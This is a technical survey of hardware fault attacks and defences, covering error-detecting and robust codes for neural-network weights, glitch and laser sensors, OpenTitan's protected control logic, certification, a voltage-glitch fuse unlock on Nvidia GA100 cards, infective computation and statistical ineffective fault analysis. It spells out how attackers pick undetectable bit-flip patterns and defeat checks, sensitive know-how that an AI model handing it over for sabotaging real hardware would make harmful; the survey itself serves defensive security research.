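With a code this short, the decoder miscorrects every triple flip. Memory usually has 8 check bits for 64 data bits, which leaves some syndromes unassigned, so the decoder flags some triple flips and miscorrects the rest. Correction also makes the code much weaker against heavy damage. If a fault scrambles all 72 bits at random, the decoder accepts or "repairs" the word in 73 of 256 cases, about 29%, because every codeword has 72 neighbours one flip away. A device that used the same check bits only for detection would accept one scrambled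 word in 256 and catch every triple flip.

### The errors that every linear code misses

Parity, duplication and the code above are all linear, meaning that the XOR of any two codewords is also a codeword. Linearity makes codes easy to build and analyse. For example, the distance of a linear code is the smallest number of 1s in any nonzero codeword (Karpovsky, 2018, *Lecture 5* of his course on secure hardware).

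Linearity also gives the attacker a way through. Let *c* be the stored codeword and *e* the error, a word with a 1 at every position that flips. The device then reads *c* ⊕ *e*. If *e* is itself a codeword, so is *c* ⊕ *e*, by the definition of a linear code. In terms of the syndrome *S*:

*S*(*c* ⊕ *e*) = *S*(*c*) ⊕ *S*(*e*) = 0 ⊕ 0 = 0

The argument holds for any value of *c*, so such an error goes undetected whatever the data are. A linear code with *k* data bits has 2^*k* − 1 of these errors, and finding one takes no effort. Karpovsky (2018) observes in *Lecture 16* that the attacker can choose any valid codeword.

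In the SECDED example, 1000 111 0 is a codeword. An error with this pattern flips the weight's sign bit and the three check bits that depend on it. It turns 0101 101 0 into 1101 010 0, so 5 becomes −3 and the syndrome stays at zero. The same four flips change the sign bit of any other weight stored in this code.

The attacker must, however, hit four exact positions and no others. Medwed argues that a precise fault on one bit may be feasible, but that one on eight bits is hardly feasible without far more effort. He therefore wants codes that are certain to catch every small error, and mentions linear codes with 32 data bits, 16 check bits and a distance of 6. A linear code with a large distance is thus a reasonable defence against an attacker with limited precision, but it gives no protection once the attacker is precise enough.

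Computing on encoded data can remove even that protection. To compute the check bits for a sum or a logical AND, the circuit needs an intermediate value derived from the data bits. If the same bit flips in both operands, the error cancels out of the predicted check bits but can remain in the result. Medwed proves that two flips can therefore go undetected, whatever the code's distance. Remainders are easier to carry through addition and multiplication, but a code that stores a single remainder beside the data also has a distance of only 2.

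### Robust codes

The check bits must depend nonlinearly on the data to prevent an error from going undetected whatever the data. Taubin and Karpovsky (2004), in *New Class of Nonlinear Systematic Error Detecting Codes*, judged codes by *Q*(*e*), the fraction of codewords that an error *e* turns into other codewords. This fraction is always 0 or 1 in a linear code, but below 1 for every error in a robust code, where designers try to minimize its largest value.

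The best-known robust code stores a value *x* with its cube, as (*x*, *x*³). The ordinary cube of an 8-bit number would not fit into 8 bits, so the device calculates in a finite field, GF(2^*r*). This is a number system of 2^*r* values in which addition is XOR and the product of two *r*-bit values is also an *r*-bit value. The familiar rules of algebra still apply, so a quadratic equation has at most two solutions.

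With *r* = 3 there are only eight values, and the usual version of the field gives these cubes:

| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*³ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Suppose the memory holds 5 with its check value 6. To change the 5 into a 4 undetected, an attacker must flip the lowest data bit and the two lower bits of the check value, which changes the 6 into a 5. If the memory had held 2 with its check value 3, the same three flips would have produced 3 with the check value 0. The table lists 4 as the check value for 3, so the device would have raised an alarm. This error goes undetected for only two of the eight data values, 4 and 5.

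The general proof is short. Let the attacker XOR *a* into the data and *b* into the check value. The result is valid only if (*x* ⊕ *a*)³ = *x*³ ⊕ *b*. Multiplying out, and remembering that equal terms cancel in pairs, gives

*a*·*x*² ⊕ *a*²·*x* ⊕ *a*³ ⊕ *b* = 0

If *a* is not zero, this is a quadratic equation in *x*, and at most two data values satisfy it. If *a* is zero, *b* must also be zero, so there was no fault. Every error therefore goes undetected for at most 2 of the 2^*r* data values. For *r* = 8, that is at most 1 in 128. If an error recurs on fresh, independent data, the code soon detects it, while a linear code can miss it every time.

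A square would be cheaper to compute than a cube, but it does not work. In these fields (*x* ⊕ *a*)² equals *x*² ⊕ *a*², so the error (*a*, *a*²) always passes. *An introduction to robust codes over finite fields* (2013) accordingly reports that binary quadratic codes have the same deficiencies as linear ones. Products of different parts of the data are another matter. Karpovsky describes check values of the form

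*w*1·*w*2 ⊕ *w*3·*w*4

which would let four 8-bit weights share a single check byte. If a fault changes *w*1 by *a*, the correct check byte changes by *a*·*w*2, and only one of the 256 possible values of *w*2 produces the change that the attacker prepared for. The bound is 1 in 256, and the check bytes add 25% to the storage instead of 100%.

Designers can also cube the check bits of an existing linear code. Taubin and Karpovsky showed that this cuts the number of errors that always go undetected by a factor of 2^*r*. In *Differential Fault Analysis Attack Resistant Architectures for the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Karpovsky, Kulikowski and Taubin applied this to one AES round with a 32-bit check value. In simulations, the circuit missed about 0.1% of faults, even when only a few gates failed.

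The protection added more than 150% to the gate count of that round, which is more than a second copy would have, although the designers expected the overhead to shrink in a full AES chip. Much of the remaining miss rate came from faults inside the checker, which was unprotected and made up about a quarter of the circuit. A smaller design in the same paper, with 35% overhead, performed well only when many gates failed at once.

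Later work tested robust codes more realistically. In *Protecting cryptographic hardware against malicious attacks by nonlinear robust codes*, Tomashevich, Neumeier and colleagues used reconfigurable chips to run large fault campaigns on a small block cipher, and found that robust codes did better than linear ones against malicious faults. In *Automatic Methods for Protection of Cryptographic Hardware against Fault Attacks*, Gay (2022) built circuits around a newer robust code that corrects small errors and detects large ones, and tested the circuits with physical faults.

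### Adding a random number

The robust bound is an average over all data values, assuming each is equally likely, so it gives no guarantee for a particular value that the attacker knows. In 2008, Cramer, Dodis and colleagues defined algebraic manipulation detection (AMD) codes in *Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing*. An AMD code stores a fresh random number with the data, which makes its bound hold for every value, including known ones.

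In its smallest form, the code stores a data byte *s*, a random byte *x* and a check byte:

(*s*, *x*, *x*³ ⊕ *s*·*x*)

The attacker may know *s* and may XOR any chosen pattern into each of the three bytes, but cannot read the stored bytes. If the attacker changes *s* by *δ* and the check byte by *t* but leaves *x* alone, the result is valid only if *δ*·*x* = *t*, which is true for exactly one value of *x*. If the attacker also changes *x*, the condition becomes a quadratic equation with at most two solutions. Because *x* is chosen at random, the chance of passing is at most 2 in 256 in either case, whatever the data.

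Longer data need hardly any more check bits. The general code splits the data into *d* parts, *s*1 to *sd*, and computes

*f*(*x*, *s*) = *x*^(*d* + 2) ⊕ *s*1·*x* ⊕ *s*2·*x*² ⊕ … ⊕ *sd*·*x*^*d*

in a field with *q* elements (*d* has to be odd in the binary case, or the leading term would cancel). An altered codeword passes only if *x* solves an equation of degree *d* + 1 at most, so the false acceptance probability, the chance that altered data pass the check, is at most (*d* + 1)/*q*. For a one-megabyte message and a probability of 2^−128, the random number and the check value together take fewer than 300 bits. No AMD code can do much better, since Cramer and colleagues prove a lower limit of about 256 bits for that probability. By their formula, a single tag for an eight-gigabyte network would need only about 316 bits, though checking it would mean reading every weight.

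*Design of reliable and secure devices by algebraic manipulation codes* (Ge, 2012) argued that SECDED codes are unsuitable for the memories of cryptographic devices and proposed AMD codes instead. *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (Genkin, Ishai and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea from stored data to whole circuits.

### Weights that the attacker knows

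Karpovsky and Wang (2014) state in *Design of Strongly Secure Communication and Computation Channels* that traditional error-detecting codes are secure only if the attacker does not know the data or cannot control the errors. An attacker normally doesn't know a cipher's intermediate values, but anyone can look up the fixed weights of a published network. Traditional codes are therefore not secure against an attacker who can also precisely control the errors in those weights.

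In the cubic code with 8-bit values and the version of the field that AES uses, the weight 5 has the check byte 01010101. An attacker who wants to change the weight to −123, or 10000101, can compute that the new check byte must be 11111100. This requires flipping the weight's sign bit and four bits of the check byte, and anyone able to make those five flips passes the check with certainty. The figure of 1 in 128 was the share of weight values for which one fixed error works, but an attacker who knows the value can pick an error that works for it.

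The table compares the codes on a network with eight billion 8-bit weights. The last two columns give the chance that an attacker with perfect aim can alter a weight without detection.

| Code | Extra storage | Weights unknown, all values equally likely | Weights known |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parity bit per weight | 1 GB | Certain | Certain |
| SECDED, 8 check bits per 64 bits | 1 GB | Certain | Certain |
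| One quadratic check byte per four weights | 2 GB | At most 1 in 256 | Certain |
| One cubic check byte per weight | 8 GB | At most 1 in 128 | Certain |
| One AMD tag for the network | About 316 bits | At most 1 in 2^128 | At most 1 in 2^128 if the tag's random number is hidden, otherwise certain |

Even when the weights are secret, some values are more likely than others, and many networks have a large number of weights at or near zero. In the quadratic code, if *w*2 is zero, changing *w*1 does not affect the check byte, so any error in *w*1 goes undetected, including a single accidental bit flip. Carlet, Levina and Taranov (2017) warn in *Kody, obnaruzhivayuschie algebraicheskie manipulyacii*, a Russian paper on AMD codes, that unevenly distributed data weaken such codes. They recommend transforming the data first or choosing a different encoding function.

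The cubic code has a similar gap. The bytes for 51 and −77 have the same cube in the AES field and differ only in the sign bit, so flipping that bit turns a weight of 0.51 into −0.77 without changing the check byte. Plain parity would catch this error. Karpovsky therefore also describes robust codes with a guaranteed minimum distance, which catch all small errors and bound the chance of missing larger ones.

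An AMD code withstands an attacker who knows the weights, but only while its random number stays hidden. Suppose the weight is 5 and the random byte is 2. The check byte is then 2³ ⊕ 5·2 = 8 ⊕ 10 = 2. For a weight of −123 and the same random byte, it would be 25. An attacker who can read the random byte can therefore change the weight to −123 and the check byte to 25, and the check will always pass. Without the random byte, the attacker has to guess how to change the check byte, because the required change is different for each of the 256 possible random bytes. Each wrong guess rules out one possibility, so a real system would need a much larger field and a limit on the number of attempts.

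The random number is hard to hide in practice. If it is stored in the same external memory as the weights, an attacker who probes the bus can read it. The guarantee also covers only attackers who XOR a chosen pattern into the stored bits. It does not cover faults that force bits to 0 or 1, because the resulting change depends on the bits' previous values. It also does not cover attackers who overwrite a whole codeword, since they can pick a new weight and a new random number, compute the matching check byte and store all three without having read the old ones.

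An attacker who can read and write the memory at will can defeat any check that uses only public rules and stored values, by running the same computation as the device. The defender needs a value that never leaves the chip, such as a secret key. With the key, the device can compute and store a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody without the key can compute for altered weights. Cramer and colleagues note that authentication becomes trivial with private, tamper-proof storage for a key, and their codes were meant for cases without such storage.

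Simple codes remain useful against the many faults that are much less precise than this. If an electromagnetic pulse scrambles ten weights at random, each has an even chance of passing its parity check, so all ten pass only once in 1,024 times. With eight check bits per word, used only for detection, even a single scrambled word escapes detection just once in 256 times. Codes also restrict attackers who use Rowhammer, since they can flip only vulnerable cells. Changing the weight 5 to −123 requires flipping one vulnerable cell without a code, and five in the right places under the cubic code. But a network has billions of weights, and an attacker who is free to choose among them may find a damaging one for which all five cells are vulnerable.

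## Sensors, protected control logic and certified chips, 2002 to 2026

Error-detecting codes protect data, but a fault can also strike the control logic and make the chip skip the check. Makers of security chips therefore add sensors that respond to the physical disturbance, and they design the control logic so that a few flipped bits rarely produce a valid command. Optical attacks made both defenses more important. Breier and Hou recount that in the first published optical attack, in 2002, researchers used a camera flash and a magnifying lens to change the value of a single memory cell in a microcontroller.

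### Detecting the disturbance

A voltage monitor compares the supply with a reference voltage and raises an alarm when they differ by too much. A clock monitor measures the time between ticks. One circuit can do both jobs by imitating the logic it protects. At each tick, it sends a signal along a chain of gates that has to reach the far end before the next tick.

Suppose the clock ticks are 10 nanoseconds apart, the slowest path through the chip's logic takes 8 nanoseconds, and the chain takes 9. If a glitch brings a tick forward to 8.5 nanoseconds, the logic has finished but the signal in the chain has not arrived, so the alarm goes off before any error occurs. A voltage dip that slows every gate by 15% has the same effect, because the chain then takes 10.35 nanoseconds and the logic 9.2. An electromagnetic pulse also delays signals, but mainly near the coil, so designers have to spread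 several chains over the chip.

These chains do not detect a laser that flips a storage cell directly. A light-sensitive diode can detect a broad flash, or daylight entering an opened package, but may miss a narrow laser spot. Another kind of sensor measures the abnormal current that a laser causes in the silicon beneath the transistors. A cipher chip from 2018 used such sensors throughout, which increased its area by 28% and its energy use by 0.3%, according to a comparison in *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* by Maji, Lee and colleagues.

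Shields cover the circuit with metal. In an active shield, the chip sends changing signals through a mesh of fine wires and raises an alarm if they arrive wrong, so it can detect someone cutting through the mesh. The back of the chip is more vulnerable. *Fault-based Cryptanalysis on Block Ciphers* (Lomne, 2015) explains that silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an attacker can aim an infrared laser through it from behind. It adds that smart-card packages are easy to open, while stacked packages make the attacker's work very difficult. GPUs are less of an obstacle than stacked packages because manufacturers usually mount the processor face down, with its back directly under the heat sink or a metal lid.

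The alarm threshold is difficult to set. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines*, written for an open-source security chip, warn that a sensor must react to real glitches without firing constantly or forcing the maker to discard good chips. Many sensors need calibration or extra circuitry to prevent false alarms, and this can make the sensors too slow to stop a fast attack. Manufacturers have traditionally included fuses that disable a faulty sensor, but an attacker may try to use them to disable a working one. The calibration data need protection for the same reason.

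### A cipher used as a sensor

Maji and colleagues tested a detector against real electromagnetic pulses on a small neural-network chip of their own. The chip uses a lightweight cipher called Craft to decrypt and check weights arriving from external memory. While the network computes, the cipher runs beside it as a sensor. The idea is that a pulse strong enough to disturb the network will probably disturb the cipher too. The circuit checks the cipher's state against predicted parity bits, one for every four bits of state.

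The network recognised users by their thumbprints, as a smart card might. The researchers searched the chip for its most vulnerable spot with the protection off. They then switched the protection on and attacked that spot, making 100,000 attempts each on the network's stored parameters, its input and its computations. The chip detected every error. The protection added 5.9% to the area and 37% to the energy per multiplication.

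There were no misses in 100,000 attempts, so the true miss rate for such pulses is probably below 0.003%. The rate could differ for other faults. The probe was 4 millimetres wide, so its pulses covered a large area, whereas a laser could hit one multiplier and leave the cipher undisturbed. Maji and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, which an operator would need to know before letting the alarm interrupt anything important.

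Their chip can first repeat the computation or request the data again, and it alerts the user only if errors recur. A chip that guards a key can use harsher measures, such as erasing the key, because its owner would rather lose the device than the secret. Erasing a neural network's published weights protects no secret, and it would let an attacker cause an outage with a harmless pulse that trips the sensor. Reloading the weights from a clean copy is more useful, although it takes the accelerator out of service temporarily.

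### Spacing out the states

Control logic usually consists of finite-state machines (FSMs). A register holds a code for the current state, and at each clock cycle the surrounding logic computes the next state from that code and its inputs. If the codes are consecutive numbers, one flipped bit can turn one valid state into another. In the example below, flipping one bit of the plain code changes a lock from "locked" to "open".

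| State | Plain code | Spaced code |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 00 | 00110 |
| Checking | 01 | 01101 |
| Open | 10 | 10011 |
| Error | 11 | 11000 |

Any two of the spaced codes differ in at least three bits, so one or two flips always produce one of the 28 unused patterns, which the circuit can treat as an attack. An attacker now needs three exact flips to open the lock. The codes also avoid 00000 and 11111, because a glitch forces a register to all zeros or all ones more easily than to a mixture.

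OpenTitan uses such codes widely. In its AES unit, any two states differ in at least three bits, and an invalid state locks the unit until a reset, according to Vogel's source-code change *[aes] Use sparse encodings for FSMs, trigger alert for invalid states*. A controller for the chip's fuse memory uses a stricter code, with 20 states encoded in 12 bits and at least five bits different between any two, according to OpenSecura's *[otp_ctrl] Switch to sparse fsm primitive*. Numbering 20 states takes only five bits, but with 12, a register set to a random value holds a valid state only about once in 205 times.

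Spacing protects the register but not the inputs to the logic. If a fault changes the signal that indicates a correct password, the lock moves from "checking" to "open" through a valid transition. Designers therefore avoid using a single bit for important signals. OpenTitan encodes "true" as 0110 and "false" as 1001, so changing one into the other takes four bit flips. The other 14 patterns are invalid, and the designer decides for each use whether it is safer to treat them as true or false. Another method carries a value and its complement through the whole circuit and continually compares them.

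Counters need protection too, since a wrong count can end a waiting period early or skip rounds of a cipher. OpenTitan duplicates sensitive counters, and in one case documented in its *Line Coverage for Module*, a mismatch between the two copies puts the circuit into a permanent error state. Duplicating a whole state machine is less efficient because, as Nasahl, Unterguggenberger and colleagues point out, each additional copy protects against only one additional fault. Their alternative, SCFI, feeds the current state and the control signals into a function that produces an invalid next state if a fault has altered any of them.

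Some of OpenTitan's rules concern how a check fails. A signal that permits a sensitive operation should come from a long calculation completed within one clock cycle, because a glitch will probably spoil it and block the operation. A signal that forbids one should come almost straight from a register, so that it returns to the correct value at the next clock tick if a glitch disturbs it.

Software needs control-flow checks because a skipped or altered instruction can send a processor to the wrong part of a program. *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023) describes a check for OpenTitan that encrypts each function differently. If a fault sends the processor into a function that the program should not call at that point, the instructions decrypt to nonsense. The scheme adds little hardware or running time, but it does not cover a wrong jump inside a function or a wrong choice between two permitted calls.

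Design software can remove all these measures before the chip is manufactured, because it deletes redundant logic, such as a second copy or a complement, to save space. According to the guidelines, it may also derive a value and its complement from a single register, in which case the two always agree and comparing them is useless. Designers have to mark such circuits so that the software leaves them unchanged, and then inspect the finished layout.

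### OpenTitan's layers

OpenTitan is a root of trust, a chip that checks a computer's software at startup and stores its keys. Google developed it with partners over seven years. Nuvoton manufactures it, and it has shipped in Chromebooks since March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Unlike most secure chips, which are proprietary, OpenTitan has a public design that attackers can search for weaknesses. *SYNFI* (2022) gives this as a reason to verify its countermeasures rigorously.

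The chip combines the methods described so far. Check bits accompany data in memory and on internal connections, and the control logic uses spaced codes. Two processor cores run the same program in step, and the chip compares their results. lowRISC, the non-profit company that looks after the project, reports that formal verification found a vulnerability in the paired cores and that the designers fixed it before manufacture.

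An alarm is useless if an attacker can silence it, so much of the design concerns how alarms are sent. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes a configuration in which a central alert handler receives alarms from 64 sources. Each alarm uses a pair of wires that should always carry opposite values, and the handler treats matching values as an alarm. The handler also sends test signals at random intervals, on average about every 31,000 clock cycles, alternating between the alarm sources and the circuits that carry out the responses. It raises an alarm if one fails to answer in time. To avoid false alarms, it does not test parts of the chip that are asleep.

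Software sorts the alarms into four classes and gets the first chance to respond. Because the same fault may have disrupted the software, the hardware takes over if a class collects too many alarms or the software does not respond before a deadline. OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification* lists wiping secrets, lowering privileges and resetting the chip among the possible responses. The circuits that carry out these responses also monitor the alert handler and act on their own if its regular signals stop.

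Individual units react without waiting for the handler. According to Chen, in *[keymgr] Continued security hardening*, the key manager disables itself after a fault and overwrites its keys with random data. It still performs operations, but with random values in place of the key. The guidelines say that finishing an operation after a fault can be sensible because it hides whether the fault worked, but that for some signature schemes a result computed from faulty inputs can be catastrophic. They therefore recommend no universal response.

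### What certification demands

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a laboratory attacks the chip. For smart cards and similar devices, it scores each successful attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and inside knowledge required, with separate scores for working out the attack and for repeating it on another chip. The product fails if an attack scores below the threshold for the level its maker has applied for. A certified chip may therefore still be vulnerable to more difficult attacks. Breier and Hou call laser injection the standard method in these laboratories, because testers have to assume a capable and motivated attacker.

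The highest level of this vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.5, assesses resistance to highly skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. Google reports that the testing laboratory Dekra evaluated Android software at this level. The software is meant to isolate sensitive workloads, including AI that runs on a phone. The certificate applies to the software and does not show that the phone's AI accelerator withstands faults.

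FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. At level 3, a module must shut down or erase its secrets when voltage or temperature leaves the normal range, or else pass tests under those conditions. Only level 4 explicitly requires protection against fault injection. A FIPS certificate is therefore weak evidence of fault resistance unless it states level 4 for physical security.

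OpenTitan's developers are aiming for Common Criteria certification. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes tests of engineering samples and production chips under a strong attack model, before their use in servers. lowRISC expected the chips to reach Google's data centres during 2026. lowRISC also says that Caliptra, an open root of trust designed to be built into data-centre processors and accelerators, reuses parts of the design.

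It is unclear whether any AI accelerator has passed a comparable evaluation for fault resistance. An evaluated root of trust would help because it checks the accelerator's startup software. But its evaluation would provide little evidence that the multipliers, memory or weights resist faults, since they lie outside the evaluated part.

### Listening for wrong weights

Sensors can also monitor for the effects of a fault inside the accelerator. When a weight changes, later values in the network change too, different transistors switch, and the supply voltage fluctuates in a slightly different pattern. *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring* (Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori, 2026) tests whether a detector can recognise that difference in binary networks, where each weight is a single bit standing for −1 or +1, so flipping the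 bit reverses the weight's sign.

The sensor sends a signal to many storage cells through the ordinary wiring of the reconfigurable chip that runs the neural network. A lower voltage slows the signal, so the number of cells it reaches before the next clock tick indicates the voltage. The sensor takes 100 million readings a second. For each run of the network, the detector divides the readings into short windows and adds up the readings in each one. It compares each sum with a threshold learned from runs with and without faults, then combines the results into a score.

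One run is often not enough to detect a fault reliably. The researchers give the example of a detector that flags 95% of faulty runs but also 36% of healthy ones. If errors in different runs are independent, raising an alarm only when at least nine of 11 runs look faulty cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.3% and increases detection to about 98%. This method suits persistent faults, which recur in every run.

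In the experiments, software flipped a random share of the weights. The table shows how long the detector took to exceed 99% detection without false alarms when the networks processed 30 images a second.

| Network | 1% of weights flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 1.43 s | 0.57 s | 0.10 s |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 1.00 s | 0.33 s | 0.23 s |
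| Convolutional, traffic signs | Not detected in acceptable time | 0.37 s | 0.17 s |

The undetected faults in the traffic-sign network lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Although the detector was trained only on flipped weights, it also recognised neurons whose outputs were stuck at 0 or 1. A code on the stored weights would miss those faults. The detector took about 0.1% of the reconfigurable chip's logic cells, and the four sensors took 3.9%, though one would have been enough.

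These results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks. The fully connected network has about 334,000 weights, so even the lowest fault rate meant more than 3,300 flips. Attackers who choose which bits to flip have ruined some integer networks with only 10 to 20 flips. Binary networks may require more, but 20 flips would be about 170 times fewer than the smallest number tested here and would probably produce a much weaker voltage signal.

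The false-alarm result is also limited because the test set contained only 10,000 fault-free runs for each network, or less than six minutes of operation at 30 images a second. A detector that averaged one false alarm an hour could easily pass this test.

Voltage readings are also sensitive data. Meyers's *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators* summarises attacks that reconstruct a network's input images or sound from a single power recording, with recognition accuracy of up to 96%. An accelerator with voltage sensors must therefore keep their readings from other users of the same chip.

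### Fuses on a mining card

In November 2026, a voltage glitch defeated the configuration fuses of Nvidia's GA100, a widely used accelerator design found in the A100 data-centre GPU. Nvidia also sold the GA100 on the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card, with most of the memory and many of the computing units disabled. Chip makers often disable parts that failed testing, or working parts they want to reserve for a more expensive product, and use fuses to record which parts stay off.

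Kate (2026) reported in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* that disturbing the supply voltage made it possible to set fuses that should have been locked. Cards sold with 8 gigabytes of usable memory then had up to 80. Nine of the ten cards examined had the full 80 gigabytes and the tenth had 64, as Ernicke also reports in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*. Between 120 and 126 computing units worked, compared with 70 on the card as sold and 108 on a normal A100. One modified card was 18% faster than an A100 in a test of 16-bit arithmetic. Kate did not test every feature that the change should unlock. Kate informed Nvidia before publishing.

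Two weaknesses combined here. The circuit that reads and guards the fuses accepted a disturbed state as valid, and for some settings, blowing another fuse gave the user more access. Nobody can practically restore a blown fuse, so Kate argues that blowing one should only add restrictions. Under that rule, an attacker able to set fuses could disable more of the card but not unlock anything.

The first weakness resembles the one in Raspberry Pi's RP2350, which accepted a valid word in the wrong place. Storing each setting together with its complement would help here. If a glitch made the memory deliver the same word twice, the two words would match when they should be opposites, and the chip could fall back to its most restrictive settings. OpenTitan's guidelines also call for stronger checks before irreversible actions, such as writing to fuse memory.

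The person who changed the settings owned the cards and had physical access to them, which a customer renting a GPU over the internet does not have. The case concerned product limits, but Nvidia also uses fuses for security features. Checking the weights would not have revealed the change, and reloading them would not have undone it.

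## Infective computation, ineffective faults and proven circuits, 2007 to 2026

Codes, sensors and comparisons all require the device to decide whether to release its output or raise an alarm. An attacker can disrupt that decision with another fault, or learn from it. Infective computation removes the decision. The device always returns an output, but any fault spreads through the computation until the output no longer helps an attacker find the key.

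Yen and Joye proposed the principle for RSA in 2000. Gierlichs, Schmidt and Tunstall applied it to block ciphers in *Infective Computation and Dummy Rounds* (2012). They pointed out that other researchers had already used a second fault to skip a final check, and three faults in total to defeat a doubled check. A check even helps an attacker trying to put the same fault into both copies of a computation, because an output appears only when the attempt has worked.

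### Spreading the error

In the scheme of Gierlichs and colleagues, the device computes every AES round twice and inserts dummy rounds at random times. The dummy rounds work on a secret block β, with a round key chosen so that the round leaves β unchanged. After each pair of real rounds, the device XORs the two results and passes the difference through a nonlinear function that maps zero to zero. It then XORs the function's output into both the cipher's data and the dummy block. Without a fault, this step changes nothing. With a fault, it adds a further error to the cipher's data and changes the dummy block from β, so later dummy rounds spread the damage. A compulsory dummy round at the end mixes its result into the cipher's output.

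Gierlichs and colleagues suggested inversion in the finite field of AES as the nonlinear function. Suppose a fault changes one byte so that the wrong byte XORed with the right one gives 2. The inverse of 2 in that field is 141, so after infection the XOR difference is 2 ⊕ 141 = 143.

The scheme's designers based their security argument on the strongest differential attack they knew, a one-byte fault at the start of the ninth round. This attack normally cuts the 2^32 possible values of four key bytes to about 2^8. The infection adds an unknown value to each of the attacker's equations, which then have 2^48 solutions and do not narrow down the key bytes.

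Battistello and Giraud (2013), in *Fault Analysis of Infective AES Computations*, broke the scheme a year later with a fault in the tenth round. Tupsamudre, Bisht and Mukhopadhyay (2014), in *Destroying Fault Invariant with Randomization*, explain why the attack worked. The compulsory dummy round spreads the infection over four bytes of the output, but AES also changes the positions of bytes, and for 12 of the 16 possible fault locations the damaged byte is not among those four. That byte carries only the earlier infection, which comes from a public function. In the paper's example, the attacker sees a difference of 143. Only 2 and 141 give 143 when XORed with their own inverse, so the attacker has two candidates for the original error and can continue much as if there were no infection.

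The infection therefore has to be random and reach every byte the fault damaged. The security argument had also covered only one known attack, not faults in general. Battistello and Giraud thought the scheme was easy to patch but saw no framework for proving a patch sound. By their count, public-key schemes published in 2001, 2003, 2005 and 2010 had each been broken within three to five years, both block-cipher schemes were flawed, and no original proposal had survived.

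Tupsamudre and colleagues extended the attack to the other four positions and proposed a repair. If the two computations differ, the device overwrites the cipher's data with the dummy block, which is random and has never been mixed with the key. Patranabis, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2015), in *Fault Tolerant Infective Countermeasure for AES*, proved the repaired scheme secure against differential fault analysis, provided that the attacker cannot skip instructions or change their order. This is a major limitation, since instruction skips are among the easiest faults to cause with a glitch. *A Note on the Security of CHES 2014 Symmetric Infective Countermeasure* then attacked the scheme through its unprotected count of executed rounds. Baksi, Saha and Sarkar (2019), in *To Infect Or Not To Infect*, complained that infective schemes still tended to appear without a proper security analysis.

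### Learning from correct outputs

Infection and detection both assume that a correct output is safe to release. Christophe Clavier showed in 2007 that a correct output can leak information. If a fault forces a byte to 0 and the output is still correct, the byte must have been 0 already. His attack needed a fault that reliably forced a known value, which is hard to achieve, so few designers worried about it.

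In 2018, *SIFA*, by Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues, removed that requirement. Statistical ineffective fault analysis works with almost any fault that affects some values more often than others, and the attacker does not have to know which values those are. The table shows what happens to a single bit that is 0 and 1 equally often, if every change to it makes the output wrong.

| What the fault does | Output correct if the bit was 0 | Output correct if the bit was 1 | Share of correct outputs where the bit was 0 |
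|---|---|---|---|
| Forces the bit to 0 | Always | Never | 100% |
| Turns 1 into 0 in 75% of cases, and 0 into 1 in 50% | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Replaces the bit with a random one | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always flips the bit | Never | Never | No correct outputs |

Only the last two faults are harmless, and real faults are rarely so even-handed. In the first two rows, the correct outputs come mostly from encryptions in which the bit was 0. To use this bias, the attacker guesses part of the last round key, works backwards from many correct outputs to the byte that the fault disturbed, and measures how unevenly its values are distributed:

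imbalance = Σ (share of value *x* − 1/256)²

The sum runs over all 256 values of the byte. A wrong guess scrambles the values, so the imbalance stays close to zero, while the right guess reveals the bias.

Comparing two or more encryptions does not help, because the attacker faults only one of them and uses the cases in which they all agree. Infection also fails, because it acts on the difference between two computations, which here is zero. Dobraunig and colleagues tested both defences with cheap clock glitches. Each attack in the table recovered four bytes of the last round key.

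| Target | Defence | Faulted encryptions | Correct outputs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit software, first chip | Encrypt twice and compare | About 1,000 | 220 |
| 8-bit software, second chip | Encrypt twice and compare | About 1,300 | 5 |
| 32-bit software | Encrypt twice and compare | About 130,000 | 22,000 |
| Hardware AES unit | Encrypt twice and compare | About 800 | 550 |
| 8-bit software, second chip | Infection, 11 dummy rounds | About 6,500 | 25 |
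| 8-bit software, second chip | Infection, 22 dummy rounds | About 9,000 | 34 |
| 8-bit software, second chip | Infection, 66 dummy rounds | About 46,000 | 180 |

At 20 faulted encryptions a second, collecting the data took between a minute and two hours. Infection slowed the attack down, but only because of the dummy rounds. An attacker who hits a dummy round gets a correct output that carries no information. The number of faults needed grows with the inverse square of the share that hit the right round, so if only one in three does, the attacker needs nine times as many as if every fault did. Dummy rounds also slow down every legitimate encryption. With 66 of them, the device computes 88 rounds instead of the 22 it needs for two encryptions.

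Limiting the number of alarms looks more promising. Even the attack on the hardware unit, which set off the fewest, would have caused about 250 alarms for four key bytes. Dobraunig and colleagues agree that a reliable fault counter would be effective, but they doubt that most devices can have one. A contactless card with an unsteady power supply might lock itself when no one is attacking it. The counter also has to survive a restart, and an attacker who can tell from the power consumption that the chip is about to update the counter can cut the power first.

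### Making every fault look the same

Correction hides whether a fault had an effect, as long as it always succeeds. With three computations and a majority vote, a single fault never changes the output, so the attacker learns nothing from a correct output. An attacker who can inject two faults can recover this information by disturbing one computation at random and putting a biased fault into another, because the vote then produces a correct result only when the biased fault had no effect. Tolerating each further fault takes two more computations.

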